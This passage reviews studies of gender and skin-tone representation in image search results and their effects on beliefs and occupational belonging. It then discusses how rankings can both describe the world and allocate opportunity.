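Kay and colleagues compared the first 100 Google image results in 2013 for each of 45 occupations with US workforce statistics. The images showed too few women in some occupations and too many in others. According to the University of Washington, women were 25% of the people in the images for "author" but 56% of actual authors, and 64% of the people in the images for "telemarketer" but half of actual telemarketers. On average, the images for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have shown about 45% women.

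To test the effect on beliefs, the researchers asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women, then asked them again two weeks later after showing them image results with an altered gender mix. For every ten percentage points more women in the images, people's estimates rose by about 0.7 points. At that rate, showing 27% women instead of 11% for "CEO" would raise the average estimate by about one point, and showing 50% would raise it by less than three. People's first estimates were already fairly accurate, so a single page of results seems to matter little. The experiment did not test the effect of seeing such pages for years.

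Images may strengthen gender bias more than text does. Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* describes a *Nature* study in which Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues analysed more than a million images and a large body of text for about 3,500 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Men predominated in 62% of the categories in Google Images and 56% in the text of Google News. In an experiment with 450 people, those who searched for images of occupations showed stronger gender associations afterwards than those who searched for text, and the difference lasted for a few days.

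### What image results do to ambitions

Metaxa and colleagues repeated the workforce comparison with 2020 data in *An Image of Society* (2021). An occupation with 50% women had about 42% women in its image results, and one with 22% people of colour had about 16%. They found little improvement since Kay and colleagues' study.

They also showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour. The mix affected people's impressions of an occupation and their sense of whether they would belong in it, and the effects depended on the viewer's gender and race. According to a summary of the study in *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), the mix also changed people's interest in the occupation and whether they expected to feel valued there. The paper also cites an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which the gender mix of image results affected whom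 people chose in a hypothetical hiring decision.

The evidence on beliefs favours showing the true proportion. If people's estimates move towards what they see, a page with 27% women makes those estimates more accurate, while pages with 11% or 50% make them less accurate.

The evidence on belonging gives a reason to go further. The present share of women among chief executives partly reflects who had opportunities decades ago, so a page with more women may better serve a girl who wonders whether she could run a company in the future. The experiments show that the mix matters, but not which mix is best. Someone who assumed that a balanced page showed the actual share of women in a field might also enter that field expecting far more women than she would find there.

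Kay and colleagues describe three possible designs for image search results, which could exaggerate the gender stereotype, match the workforce or balance the genders, and decline to choose between them. They expect a balanced page to seem worse to searchers at first, since people prefer images that fit the stereotype. The share of women in the results also doesn't measure how the images portray them. Searches for "female construction worker" returned models posing in skimpy costumes, and adding more such pictures would raise the share of women without helping anyone feel that they belonged.

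### What people search for

Occupations may be the wrong basis for a general rule. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 image searches that 643 US residents made in 2020, and reran them on Google and Bing in 2022. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, such as "tuxedo" or "stretching", a category that excludes searches for a celebrity or for "fall outfits women". Fashion made up more than 30% of these open-ended searches.

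In the fifteen most common search categories, women's share did not differ significantly from their 50.4% share of the US population. This is weak evidence of balance because the categories were small. In sports, for example, the plausible range for women's share was 19% to 48%.

The results were clearly skewed towards light skin, with about two-thirds of the images showing people with one of the three lightest tones on a ten-point scale. But Gleason and colleagues had no data on skin tones in the population, so they compared the average with the midpoint of the scale. Like equal shares, the midpoint is a stipulated target, and a page that matched the US population might not meet it. They write that a finding of bias requires a "normatively defensible baseline", but neither the census nor the workforce is an obvious one for someone choosing a tuxedo.

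Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" when searching for people. They may have had to ask for results that other users got by default. A search engine could fix that by learning what each searcher finds useful, without setting a target for the whole population.

### Lists that do both

Many rankings both describe the world and allocate opportunities. A chatbot's list of leading physicists shows a student who is prominent, and it may also affect who is next invited to speak. Image results describe an occupation and influence who enters it. Distinguishing the two functions clarifies what is at stake in each, but it doesn't determine a single target.

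An operator can sometimes show the existing inequality separately from the ranking that corrects it. A search engine could show a balanced page of chief executives and state the actual share of women beside it. The network in the running example could offer a "most followed" list and a list of "accounts worth following", with a target for the minority only on the second.

Even when the lists are separate, the factual one still affects who gets attention, because people also follow accounts they find on a "most followed" list. Suppose readers pay equal attention to both lists. The factual list would almost certainly contain no minority members, so if the other list gave the minority 20% of its exposure, the minority's overall share would be 10%, slightly less than its share of the links. To raise the overall share to 20%, the other list would have to give the minority 40%.
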